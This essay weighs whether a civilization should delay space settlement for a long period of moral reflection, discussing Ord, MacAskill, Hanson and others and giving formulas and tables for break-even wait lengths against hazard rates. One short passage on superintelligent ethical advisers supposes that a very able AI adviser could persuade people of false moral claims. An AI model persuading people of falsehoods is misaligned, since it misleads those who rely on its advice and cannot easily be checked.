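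Conquest and wealth also influenced which values spread. Britain exported its opposition to slavery when it was the strongest power in the world, and liberal values advanced again after the defeat of Nazi Germany and the collapse of the Soviet Union. If Germany had won, many more people might now approve of Nazi values. This kind of selection leads towards correct values only if correct values help societies to win. They may sometimes help, since free inquiry is useful to a government that wants better technology. But Huemer himself regards loyalty to one's own group at the expense of others as a bias, and he attributes it to the success of groups that taught it.

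The choice of issues is another difficulty. Huemer says it is hard to think of a subject on which attitudes have become less liberal, and people who value equality and dignity will agree that his nine examples are improvements. Someone who cares more about piety, chastity or obedience would make a different list and see decline. Even by liberal standards the list is incomplete, since it leaves out animal farming, which Brown thinks we know is cruel and do because everyone does.

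His example also limits the argument that people always approve of their own values. People can approve of their principles and still condemn what they do. Romans who called slavery unnatural but bought slaves could have condemned their own conduct in this way. When people stop doing something they already thought wrong, the change is an improvement by their own earlier standards, not only by those of their descendants. But a realist would say those earlier standards could also be mistaken.

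Most of the changes on Huemer's list are also about ending cruelty or exclusion. How badly a civilization that settles space errs in its values may depend more on its views about whether it is good to create additional happy people, what a good life consists of, and which computer programs have experiences. There is no comparable trend on these questions. Philosophers still disagree about the first two, and the third has hardly arisen. Someone might therefore be confident that people will keep abolishing cruelties but have no idea whether they would find the right way to use a galaxy.

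### What would carry over to a deliberate pause

During a deliberate pause, people could still argue from consistency, and reformers could still persuade others one step at a time. A civilization that had made itself safe and rich would also have the conditions that Buchanan and Powell consider favourable for moral progress. It could do better than its ancestors at acting on values it already held, because phasing out a profitable cruelty over thousands of years would make each step cheaper.

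A civilization that had learned to prevent wars and upheavals, and had already invented most of what it could, would have few of the disturbances that helped end British slavery. The British abolitionists needed the loss of the American colonies to make slavery a political issue. In 1832 Parliament reformed its elections for reasons unrelated to slavery, which brought in new members who were readier to end it. In the same period, new industries were enriching people who had no stake in the old arrangement. If such a civilization had a single government, it would also have no neighbours whose different customs it could learn from, though it would no longer risk having a conqueror's values forced on it.

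Hopster finds that values have tended to shift when people whom a society had excluded joined the debate, as women and the descendants of slaves did. A pause could bring everyone alive into the debate, but not the people who would live in the settlements or any digital minds they might create, since none of them would exist until after the decision to launch.

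## Whether a deliberate waiting period would improve a civilization's values

Past moral improvement owed a good deal to accidents such as wars, lost colonies and new industries. A civilization that waited on purpose would have to improve its values in some other way, and several writers have suggested how. Their critics doubt that anyone could enforce such a wait safely, or that people would think any better during it.

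### What advocates propose

Ord's long reflection begins only once people have reached "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", according to *What is existential security*, a post made up largely of quotations from *The Precipice*. They can then spend centuries on ethics without seriously risking their survival in each one.

MacAskill gives more detail in *What We Owe the Future*, where he calls for experiment as well as debate. Societies would try out different ways of living, fairly free migration would let people choose between them, and their choices would be some evidence of which societies are better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, above all by people in power, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. A high birth rate or a fast-growing economy would not count as evidence that a society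 has good morals. Nobody would take large steps that later generations could not undo, such as settling other star systems.

Proposed lengths for the waiting period range from centuries to a million years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals of centuries from Ord, "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute's agenda, and a million years from MacAskill. Waiting a million years would lose about ten thousand times as much of the reachable universe as waiting a century.

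*For A Deep Reflection* (2026) concedes that nobody could halt progress for a thousand years of reflection, but argues that so long a pause would be unnecessary. Once AI can do intellectual work, a few years of reflection with superintelligent advisers, meaning systems far more capable than the best human thinkers, might achieve more than people alone could in a millennium. A ten-year wait would lose about one part in 550 million. The hope is that good advice would reveal valuable options that few people would think of, prevent errors as bad as spreading slavery through space, and keep the universe from going to whoever competes for it most ruthlessly.

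A reader of the essay replied that AI systems are good at combining existing ideas but not at original thought, so reflection would still proceed at human speed. That may well be wrong about future systems. Checking an AI's advice on ethics looks harder than producing it. Mathematicians can verify a proof no matter what wrote it, but nobody has a comparable way to verify ethical claims. People would have to judge their AI advisers by whether the arguments persuaded them, and a very able adviser could persuade them of something false.

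The essay argues that people who doubt that more reflection would improve big decisions should want less of it than we have now, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present amount were exactly right. But someone can consistently hold that thought helps up to a point and then stops making much difference. A committee may decide better after a month of argument than after an hour, but no better after a century.

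MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses viatopia to mean a halfway stage at which a society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which fixes the most urgent problems one by one. He says that utopians have a poor record and that piecemeal engineers have no way to choose between urgent problems that arrive together.

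The definition of viatopia covers only where a society is heading, so people could not tell by observation whether they lived in one. MacAskill therefore lists things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions for choosing a direction well, including open options, people who are willing to examine their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. A civilization could have all of these and still send out probes, so long as the settlers could change course later. The long reflection is thus one version of viatopia, and he no longer treats it as the only one. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he also regards doubt about whether anyone can deliberately steer towards a better future as "the strongest argument" against his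 approach.

### How waiting could help

More argument would help most where people disagree about facts or have made mistakes in reasoning. Two people may differ over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle their disagreement without changing either person's moral principles. Nick Bostrom has suggested that human brains are badly suited to philosophy, and that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of doing it. If so, the subject's slow progress is a poor guide to what better thinkers could achieve.

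Evidence about minds may matter more. In the earlier example of a pleasant society that treats its digital minds as software, that mistake lost 79 percent of the achievable value. A civilization that stayed at home could build a few such minds, study them, and learn what makes their lives go well before it filled galaxies with them. It might fail, because nobody yet knows what would prove that a program has experiences. But a mistake made when there were only a thousand such minds would affect far fewer of them than the same mistake made when there were 10^38.

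Trying out different ways of life would produce evidence that argument can't, though migration is a noisy measure of how good each one is. A society could attract people by living off its neighbours, for example by raising no children, spending the savings on comfort, and relying on other societies to produce newcomers. Under MacAskill's limit on population, a country that everyone wanted to join would soon have to stop admitting people, and migration would no longer measure its appeal. Migration also leaves out the preferences of farm animals and captive programs, which cannot emigrate.

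A waiting period would also give groups time to bargain over claims to galaxies before anyone has left to settle them. Once settlers are established, those who arrived first have little reason to negotiate.

### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson, whose model of grabby civilizations gives a reason to hurry, objects to the long reflection on political grounds. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an EA Forum post, excerpts his argument. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices in a society push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would therefore be much harder than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, which means stopping only a few exceptional events. It would take coordination so intrusive that it would amount to world government.

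Such a regime might also never end. People who grew up in it would come to see a static world of philosophical discussion as proper, even ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that. If twenty blocs all had to agree, and each was independently 90 percent likely to, a given vote would succeed only 12 percent of the time. Later votes would have better odds if people grew impatient with the regime, but Hanson expects them to grow more attached to it.

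One remedy is to reverse the default, so that the wait ends on a fixed date unless every bloc votes to extend it. A single bloc could then block an extension. The deadline would not bind a government strong enough to ignore it, and it might cut off a debate that was about to make progress.

Several people on the forum told Hanson that the alternatives were worse. One pointed out that human societies changed very little for most of history, so people may be better adapted to a static world than he assumes. Another attributed the disagreement to values, since Hanson has described a future society of emulated human brains, the "Age of Em", and does not seem to mind that it contains little of what most people care about. Hanson replied that he valued a great deal in that society, more than in today's world, and would prefer it to an eternal reflection. He also doubted that rules written after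 a long reflection would improve later ages. His critics in the thread did not answer this doubt, which does not depend on unusual values.

The more direct reply is that a civilization could let cities, families and customs change freely and forbid only launches beyond the solar system. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But a single self-copying probe is enough to begin settling a galaxy, so the ban would have to stop every launch. Suppose a thousand groups are able to launch, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of evading the ban. The chance that none succeeds is 99 percent over ten years, 37 percent over a thousand, and about one in 22,000 over ten thousand. If these odds are anywhere near right, the ban could be enforced for the short reflection that *For A Deep Reflection* describes, but not for MacAskill's ten thousand years of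 debate unless nearly everyone wanted it.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people would keep to a long pause. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, each of which would have to give up some of its own interests for people further from them in time than they are from the builders of the pyramids. A group that values reaching the galaxy first will also be tempted to break the pause. Because everyone can foresee this, and because staying gains a group less the likelier it seems that someone else will leave, the pause may fail before it begins. The incentive to leave would weaken if the groups had first agreed how to divide the galaxies and could enforce the agreement, since a group that left early would be risking a guaranteed share to win a larger one.

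Stocker's deeper objection is that a civilization might have to make irreversible choices before it could begin the reflection meant to examine them. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons, and making people wise enough to reflect might require altering their brains. He considers the reply that a large enough computer could finish the reflection quickly. By one estimate, all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10^36 operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 a second. He answers that building such a machine would be as dangerous as the period it was meant to replace. Some irreversible choices do seem unavoidable on any path to safety. That weakens the claim that a reflection could start with every option open, but a civilization that had chosen its government too early could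 still gain from not deciding the fate of 20 billion galaxies in the same decade.

The other worry is the government that runs the pause. It would decide who may launch, who takes part in the debate and when the debate ends, and its officials could use those powers to make their own position permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to fear this even if the rulers mean well. If one person in a million would arrive at the correct moral view, the present population contains about 8,000 such people, but a ruling group of a hundred people chosen at random has only a one in 10,000 chance of including any. Tyrants could also entrench themselves without a pause, by launching first and keeping control of what they settle. They would have less time to consolidate power than during a pause, but their mistakes would be beyond correction.

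### Thinking without testing

Another objection is that a pause would make people reason worse. Competition punishes false beliefs. An army that misunderstands its weapons loses, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, but a school of moral philosophy can be wrong for centuries without anyone noticing. In a society with no wars and no growth, ideas would spread because they were flattering, fun to believe, or useful for shaming opponents. Once total output stops rising, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people would use moral arguments to argue that their own group deserves more.

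Competition mostly tests beliefs about the physical world and about what other people will pay for, and it rewarded slaveholders for a very long time. But it plausibly also trains people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome results, and they carry these habits over into ethics. That is a reason to keep science, trade and rivalry going during a waiting period.

Humanity could keep growing rapidly at home during a wait of a few centuries, but not during one of ten thousand years. It uses energy at about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the sun puts out about 4 × 10^26. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach the sun's whole output in about 1,500 years.

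Stocker also argues that although Aristotle's circumstances explain his defence of slavery, the circumstances of great thinkers may explain their strengths too. It is therefore not obvious that people would do better philosophy in conditions designed to be calm. Those conditions would not be neutral either. If a society had created and destroyed trillions of digital minds before its long reflection, its philosophers would have the same motive to excuse this as Aristotle had to excuse slavery. This is a reason to expect less from waiting, but it doesn't make launching now more promising, because a civilization that launched would take its existing excuses with it.

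The reader who doubted AI's originality also objected that errors build up in long chains of reasoning unless people stop to check them against the world, which he called "as true in the realm of morality as in any other". He favoured reflecting while expanding. Some lessons may be available only from other worlds. If ten settlements that had lost touch with each other separately came to reject the same practice, that would be much better evidence of moral truth than the abolition of slavery, which may have had a single origin.

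Civilizations could get some of this evidence with little delay. Habitats around the sun could agree not to communicate for a few centuries, and reports from a settlement at the nearest star would take a little over four years to reach home. But a trial settlement might send out probes of its own and so begin the expansion itself. Travellers could also reflect on the way. A ship that covers a million light years at 80 percent of light speed takes 1.25 million years by clocks at home and 750,000 by its own. But the lightest designs weigh 30 grams and carry machinery rather than a crew, and a crew that decided during the trip that settlement was wrong would still need a way to stop others from settling.

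### Drift

A long period of reflection could also change people's values without improving them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that much of today's moral agreement exists because people have hardly begun to reflect, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought also cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which finds that over the past 40 years Western countries have grown more accepting of divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, while Africa and Asia have not changed or have moved the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not vetted the study, and its result depends on which values are measured.

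Suppose a society's values moved one random step per generation, as in the earlier coin-toss example. After 400 generations, or roughly ten thousand years, they would typically be 20 steps from where they began. That would be worse than no change, because morality involves many separate questions, and random movement across them is nearly always at close to a right angle to the direction of the correct values. A society that started 20 steps from the correct values and drifted 20 steps at a right angle would end up about 28 steps away.

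Even a slight pull towards better values would change this, given enough time, because the effect of a pull grows in proportion to time, while random drift grows only with its square root. Suppose values move one step each generation, with a 52.5 percent chance that the step is an improvement. After a hundred generations, the pull has produced a net gain of 5 steps, but typical drift is about 10, so luck still dominates. After ten thousand generations, the figures are 500 and 100. The case for a very long reflection therefore requires at least a weak pull, and the case for a short one requires a strong pull. Superintelligent advisers might provide a strong pull by fitting many generations of argument into a few years, but this would also fit many generations of drift into the same period.

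### Whether people would agree

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought asks whether most people with power would, under good conditions, reach the correct view of what makes a future good and be moved to act on it. Reflection redirects only people who want to do whatever is best, even if it is something they had never considered. This motive is unusual, and someone may fight racism wholeheartedly without it, carrying on even after learning that another cause matters more.

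Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread agreement about health, wealth and freedom is less encouraging than it looks, because it comes mostly from these things being useful. They expect it to break down once people can design lives to order, as in the earlier example of the happiness machines. Some agreement is only conformity. The Mormon Church defended polygamy for decades until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, received a revelation that ended it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

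If moral realism is true, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same beliefs, but those beliefs may be strange and unwelcome. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief necessarily motivates the person who holds it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth without acting on it, like the many people who believe they ought to give more but don't.

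If anti-realism is true, there is no objective moral truth to draw people toward the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians and want to maximize pleasure minus pain. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of an immense range of possible experiences are best. Nothing outside their own preferences would settle these questions, so they would be extremely unlikely to agree on all of them. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to move from their starting views.

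Good advice might not improve people's values. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve the aims they already have, and people may do the same with machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer suspects that, after endless reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Nobody could have explained online privacy to a Sumerian priest, and an argument that would persuade someone after a million years may similarly fail to persuade them now.

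Growing wealth gives some hope, since people soon run out of things to buy for themselves and may turn to helping others. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this by looking at billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, they earn $800 billion a year and give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent. But philanthropy makes up perhaps 20 to 50 percent of billionaires' spending, by the same estimates. This suggests that much of the rest of their income has not yet been committed to any use, and it could still go to things like shrines and private galaxies instead of helping others.

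The argument against convergence is a persuasive reason to doubt that waiting would lead to exact agreement, which a near-best future requires if value has a narrow target and grows in proportion to resources. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that waiting would help at all. Two utilitarians who disagreed about the best possible experience would still agree that torture is bad and that digital minds matter if they can feel. Even if waiting only spread those two beliefs, it would remove a large part of the value error in the earlier examples.

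### Trade between people who still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for an exchange that both sides think improves the world. For example, Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a cosmic scale the gains could be huge. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority holds the total view, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority everything else. Each side gets nearly all it wants, and the minority gives up one galaxy in 20 billion.

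For this bargain to work, some people must have reached the correct view and be willing to spend resources on it, though Moorhouse and MacAskill think a tiny minority might be enough. The parties must also strike the bargain before general settlement, while they are still trading claims. Trade works best between people who want different things, or who can be satisfied by the same thing. For example, those who value only bliss and those who value only wisdom could jointly create people who are both blissful and wise. Two groups that each want every galaxy for incompatible purposes have little to offer each other. The same is true of people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship.

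This is the most likely outcome if the total view or something like it is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people who want resources without limit. If N is 1,000, altruists would control about 1 percent of that group's resources, and even fewer people would have the correct altruistic view.

Waiting can make it harder to agree on how to divide the universe. People who are not yet rich may gladly give up distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but people who already have all the comfort they can use may want only more galaxies. Reflection could also make agreement harder if it converts people to views on which value grows with resources, since each convert to a mistaken view of this kind would compete for the same territory. People who have not yet reflected also don't know which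 view they will end up holding, which may make them more willing to accept fair rules. These considerations favour agreeing early on how to divide the universe and reflecting afterwards on how to use one's share.

Threats could undo the gains. Alice, who does not care about animals, could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had never existed. Suppose 1 percent of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the rest goes to the best uses. If the worst uses are as bad as the best are good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98 percent of the maximum. If they are a hundred times as bad, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −1 percent of the maximum. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose much of their share to people who do.

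Moorhouse and MacAskill work out what trade would achieve under different theories of value, assuming a small but significant share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| How value behaves | If some groups carry out threats | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| It has a ceiling, good and bad cancel first, and bad weighs about the same as good | Mostly great future likely | Mostly great future likely |
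| The same, but bad weighs much more than good | Unlikely | Likely |
| It has a ceiling, with good and bad totalled separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| It grows without limit, and bad weighs about the same as good | Uncertain | Doubtful, unless the view combines well with others |
| It grows without limit, and bad weighs much more than good | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Preventing threats changes the outcome in the second and third rows, so using the wait to design laws against extortion might be more valuable than using it to work on ethical theory. Nobody knows how to write such laws. Existing legal systems forbid blackmail and threats of violence but allow many other damaging threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that groups with very different values would agree on where to draw the line.

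### If people would converge anyway, or never

If any open and well-informed society eventually finds the correct values, settlers would find them too. A civilization could then launch early without losing much, provided it sent people or minds able to change their views and nobody made the first settlements permanent. Waiting would still be worthwhile if finding those values depended on something only the home civilization had, such as safety from rivals or billions of people talking to each other. It would also be worthwhile if the civilization planned to send probes with fixed goals, because they could not correct mistaken values later.

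If people would never agree on values, a wait meant to last until they did would have no natural end, and its most likely result would be Hanson's eternal regime. A shorter wait could still correct factual mistakes and leave time to draw up a division of the universe and some protection against threats. Once the division and protection were in place, there would be little reason to keep waiting. Permanent disagreement also gives people a reason to seize power, because anyone who expects nobody else to share their values may conclude that the only good future is one they control.

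Moorhouse and MacAskill answer this with the example of someone who holds a billionth of the world's power. If that person increased their power a hundredfold, they might raise the value of the future by a millionth of what it would be if they ruled everything. If many different minds would come to agree on the truth, the future is already worth far more, and small improvements to it are worth more than that personal gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think people should act mainly on the assumption that wide agreement is possible, even if they doubt it. The same reasoning applies to choosing a launch date, as it did to the doubt about how fragile value is.

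Reflection might persuade some people and not others. If value grows in proportion to resources and the two groups have nothing to trade, the value of the future is roughly proportional to the share of resources that people with the correct view control. A wait that raised their share from 1 percent to 2 percent would then double the value of the future, even though people with mistaken views would still control the other 98 percent.

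## Setting the cost of delay against the cost of error

Suppose that waiting would double the value of the future, for example by doubling the share of resources that people with the correct view control. How long a wait this justifies depends on the dangers of waiting. If the only loss were the galaxies that slip out of reach, a civilization could wait more than three billion years and still gain overall. If it also had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying itself, the limit would be about 690,000 years. If every century carried the one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe that Ord estimates for this one, the limit would be about 380 years.

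### The break-even gain

These limits come from a short formula. Take the total view, give later benefits the same weight as earlier ones, and measure value as a share of what an ideal launch today would achieve. Let a be the share that a civilization can expect if it launches now. Let b be the share it could expect with the values it will hold after T years, leaving aside what the delay costs. Each year of delay removes a fraction d of this value because galaxies pass out of reach. It removes a further fraction h, the hazard rate, because the civilization may die out or lose the ability to launch. Over T years the two losses come to about (d + h)T, so waiting is better when

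(b − a)/b > (d + h)T.

The right-hand side is the break-even gain, the smallest improvement in expected values that makes a delay of that length worthwhile. When it exceeds about a tenth, the yearly losses overlap noticeably, and the exact figure is 1 − e^(−(d + h)T). The table uses one part in 5.5 billion for d.

| Length of wait | Break-even gain with no hazard | Hazard of one in 100 million a year | Hazard of one in a million a year | Hazard of one in 10,000 a year |
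|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 2 in 10 million | 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 10,000 years | 2 in a million | 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 million years | 0.018 percent | 1 percent | 63 percent | over 99.99 percent |
| 10 million years | 0.18 percent | 10 percent | over 99.99 percent | over 99.99 percent |

A civilization that would achieve 50 percent of the possible value by launching now, and that faces a hazard of one in a million a year, should therefore wait 1,000 years if it expects the wait to raise that share to 50.05 percent. A small chance of a large improvement can also justify waiting. If the wait has a one in ten chance of raising 50 percent to 60 and otherwise changes nothing, then b is 51 percent, and the gain of about 2 percent justifies waiting nearly 20,000 years. If the Athenians' 2,300-year wait removed their whole value error of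 40 percent, it would have been worthwhile at any hazard rate below about one in 4,500 a year.

The formula so far assumes that settlers keep whatever values they leave with. If they might instead correct their values and end up about where a waiting civilization would have been, the gain shrinks to p(b − a)/b, where p is the probability that their original values persist. With p at 10 percent, the Athenians' gain justifies waiting about 40,000 years at a hazard of one in a million a year, but only 400 years at one in 10,000.

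### Estimates of the hazard

The table shows that h matters a great deal, and estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Ord's estimates for the present century. Ord puts the risk from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000, or one in a million a year. He puts the total risk at one in six, or about one in 550 a year, because he thinks engineered diseases, artificial intelligence and other human inventions are far more dangerous than nature. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high.

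Nobody can check these figures against a record of extinct civilizations. The estimate of natural risk is the best supported, since it rests on events that leave traces in rocks and fossils. Ord's one in six applies to the present, which is more dangerous than the time in which a long reflection would begin. By then, one in a million a year may even be too high, since the civilization could probably deflect asteroids.

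### The best length of wait

The break-even gain shows whether a particular wait is better than none. Finding the best wait requires some assumption about how values improve over time. Suppose a civilization starts at half of the achievable value and halves the remaining gap every 500 years. It would reach 75 percent after 500 years, 87.5 percent after 1,000 and almost 94 percent after 1,500. It should keep waiting as long as one more year improves its expected value by a larger fraction than the year costs, and launch when the two are equal:

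b′(T)/b(T) = d + h,

where b′(T) is the yearly increase in b after T years. At the start, values improve by about 0.14 percent a year, millions of times more than d. After 4,700 years the gap is only 0.07 percent and the improvement has slowed to one part in a million a year. At a hazard of one in a million, that is the moment to launch.

The next table gives the best wait for several hazard rates and the share of achievable value that wait yields. For comparison, it includes waits that advocates of a long reflection have proposed, from a few centuries to a million years. Launching now would yield 50 percent in every row.

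| Hazard per year | Best wait | Value at best wait | Value after 300 years | Value after 10,000 years | Value after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,900 years | over 99.99 percent | 67 percent | over 99.99 percent | 99.98 percent |
| One in a million | 4,700 years | 99.5 percent | 67 percent | 99 percent | 37 percent |
| One in 100,000 | 3,100 years | 96 percent | 67 percent | 90 percent | under 0.01 percent |
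| One in 10,000 | 1,450 years | 81 percent | 65 percent | 37 percent | effectively 0 |
| One in 1,000 | 130 years | 51 percent | just under 50 percent | under 0.01 percent | effectively 0 |

A very long wait makes sense only for a civilization that is sure it is safe. MacAskill's ten-thousand-year wait would be almost ideal if the hazard were one in a million a year, but worse than launching now if it were one in 10,000. Waiting three centuries captures only about a third of the possible improvement, but does little harm even if the hazard is high. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argued more generally that the danger of dying out during a reflection should limit its length.

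The best wait also depends on the speed of improvement. On the path above, the gap halves twice in a thousand years. If five years of AI-assisted thought did the same, as hoped in *For A Deep Reflection*, the gap would halve every two and a half years. The following table gives the best wait at this and other speeds.

| Time to halve the gap | Best wait with no hazard | One in a million a year | One in 10,000 a year | One in 550 a year |
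|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 93,000 years | 31,000 years | 1,300 years | launch now |
| 500 years | 10,900 years | 4,700 years | 1,450 years | launch now |
| 50 years | 1,260 years | 640 years | 310 years | 105 years |
| 2.5 years | 74 years | 43 years | 26 years | 16 years |
| Never (no progress) | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| Values get worse | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |

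At Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk per century, a civilization that needs 500 years to halve the gap should expand at once, because even the first year of waiting loses more value than it gains. If it improved at the speed of AI instead, it should wait 16 years and would expect to end up with about 97 percent of the achievable value. Slower progress makes the best wait longer when waiting is safe, because improvement stays worth waiting for over more years, but shorter when waiting is dangerous, because each year brings too little improvement to justify the risk.

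The best wait is also shorter if settlers can correct their own errors. Suppose the gap halves every 500 years, errors have a 10 percent chance of persisting, and settlers who correct themselves reach the full value. The best wait is then 9,300 years with no hazard and 3,100 years with a hazard of one in a million a year. At one in 10,000 a year, the civilization should launch immediately.

### No progress, decline and luck

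If values never improve, any wait is a loss, but a perfectly safe civilization that waits ten thousand years loses only about two parts in a million.

Decline is much worse. If the share of value a civilization could achieve halved every 5,000 years, it would fall from 50 percent to 12.5 percent over ten thousand years, and the lost galaxies would hardly matter by comparison. Suppose instead that over a thousand years a civilization's values will either improve, raising its share from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, or get worse, lowering it to 12.5 percent. At a hazard of one in a million a year, waiting is worthwhile if the probability of improvement is above 50.07 percent. Losses from delay raise that threshold by only 0.07 percentage points. Whether to wait therefore depends almost entirely on whether reflection is more likely to improve values than to corrupt them, so Hanson's fear of a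 stagnant world government is a more serious objection than any from cosmology.

Improvement might also come in rare jumps, as abolition perhaps did. Suppose each century brings a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough that would raise a civilization from half the achievable value to all of it. Waiting is better than launching if the yearly chance of a breakthrough, one in 5,000, is greater than d + h. Since the odds are the same every year, a civilization with a lower hazard than that should wait until the breakthrough comes. If the chance is only 0.1 percent a century, waiting is worthwhile only at hazards below one in 100,000 a year. The civilization would not know the chance, though, and after 5,000 years without a breakthrough it should suspect that its estimate was too high.

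### The same comparison as areas under a curve

Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* sets out a more general method for comparing changes to the long-run future. He plots the value humanity produces at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Launching late shifts the curve to the right. Better values stretch it upwards, which Ord calls an enhancement.

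If the future has a fixed end date, a delay that shifts the whole curve of value over time right by T years adds T years at the present level of value and removes T years at the final level. The loss is T multiplied by the difference between the two levels, however long the future lasts. An enhancement raises the value of every year by the same proportion, so its worth grows with the length of the future. If value stays on a high plateau for most of that time, better values outweigh a delay whenever the percentage improvement is larger than the delay as a percentage of the future's length.

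Ord's curve also reproduces the yearly loss rates that follow from the geometry of the reachable universe, 3/R and 4/R. He observes in a footnote that the value a spreading civilization gains each year would grow as the square of time if each new place gave it a fixed stock of resources, and as the cube if each gave it a continuing stream, such as starlight. A curve that rises as the square of time ends at three times its average height, so losing the final year loses three average years' worth of value. For a curve that rises as the cube, the multiple is four. These multiples are the 3 and 4 in the loss rates.

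Ord treats a change in humanity's chance of surviving the near future like an enhancement, because it too multiplies the value of the whole future. A 1 percent fall in the chance of survival therefore cancels a 1 percent improvement in values. This is why the break-even formula can include both hT, which measures danger, and (b − a)/b, which measures morality. Ord calculates that if the future lasts a million years, a year's advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival, and he thinks the improvement in survival looks much easier to achieve.

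The fixed end date is an assumption, and Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that the value of progress depends on it. If an external event such as the sun burning out ends humanity, reaching a better world a year earlier adds a year at the best level. If humanity's own development brings about its end, the end also comes a year earlier, and progress only skips a year at the present level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album. In this second case, delay adds a year at the present level and removes none from the end. So if settlers live on stored fuel that lasts equally long whenever they begin to use it, launching late loses them only the galaxies that have passed out of reach. Settlers who depend on starlight have a fixed deadline, so launching late also shortens the time they have.

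Ord warns that many apparent enhancements would have happened later anyway, so making them now improves only the years in between. He thinks this is a serious problem, and that enhancements made shortly before some form of lock-in are the most likely to avoid it. If settlers would eventually abandon slavery wherever they went, an Athenian reform before launch would be a temporary gain. The persistence probability p measures how likely a reform is to avoid this problem.

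### How much the guesses matter

Only d, among the inputs, is based on measurement. Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* argues that the far future is unpredictable as well as very big, and the shares a and b are predictions about billions of years. A different curve for moral improvement could give a different best wait, and there is no evidence that values improve by halving a gap at regular intervals.

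The best wait is less sensitive to the hazard rate than one might expect. If the gap halves every 500 years, a tenfold rise in the hazard shortens the best wait by about 1,700 years, as long as the hazard is small. Suppose a civilization thinks its hazard is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million a year. Its best wait is about 680 years, longer than the 460 years it would get by using the average hazard of about one in 2,000. The extra time adds almost no risk if the hazard is low, and if the hazard is high, the civilization will often have ended by then anyway. By waiting 680 years it can expect 61 percent of the achievable value, against 50 percent for launching now.

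Nor does a civilization need to forecast ten thousand years of moral history before deciding. It can ask each century whether the next one is worth waiting for. At a hazard of one in a million a year, another century is worth waiting for if it will improve the expected value of the launch by one part in 10,000. (This test can fail if a period of stagnation comes before a large improvement, in which case the civilization has to compare longer waits as well.)

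But nobody could detect an improvement of one part in 10,000. For a civilization this safe, the size of the gain hardly matters as long as it is positive, and we can't use a formula to find out whether it is. We can therefore tolerate errors in the inputs about how much values will improve, but not about whether they will improve or get worse.

### If the danger never ends

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that writers on the long-term future exaggerate what is at stake because they ignore background risk, the danger that remains after people have dealt with any particular threat. He starts from an estimate that settling the Milky Way would allow 10^36 future lives, which assumes that civilization survives for the whole period. If civilization has a 20 percent chance of dying out each century, the expected number is about 4 × 10^25,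 and even at 0.1 percent a century it is about 10^28. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to reduce its risk of dying out to under two in a million per century.

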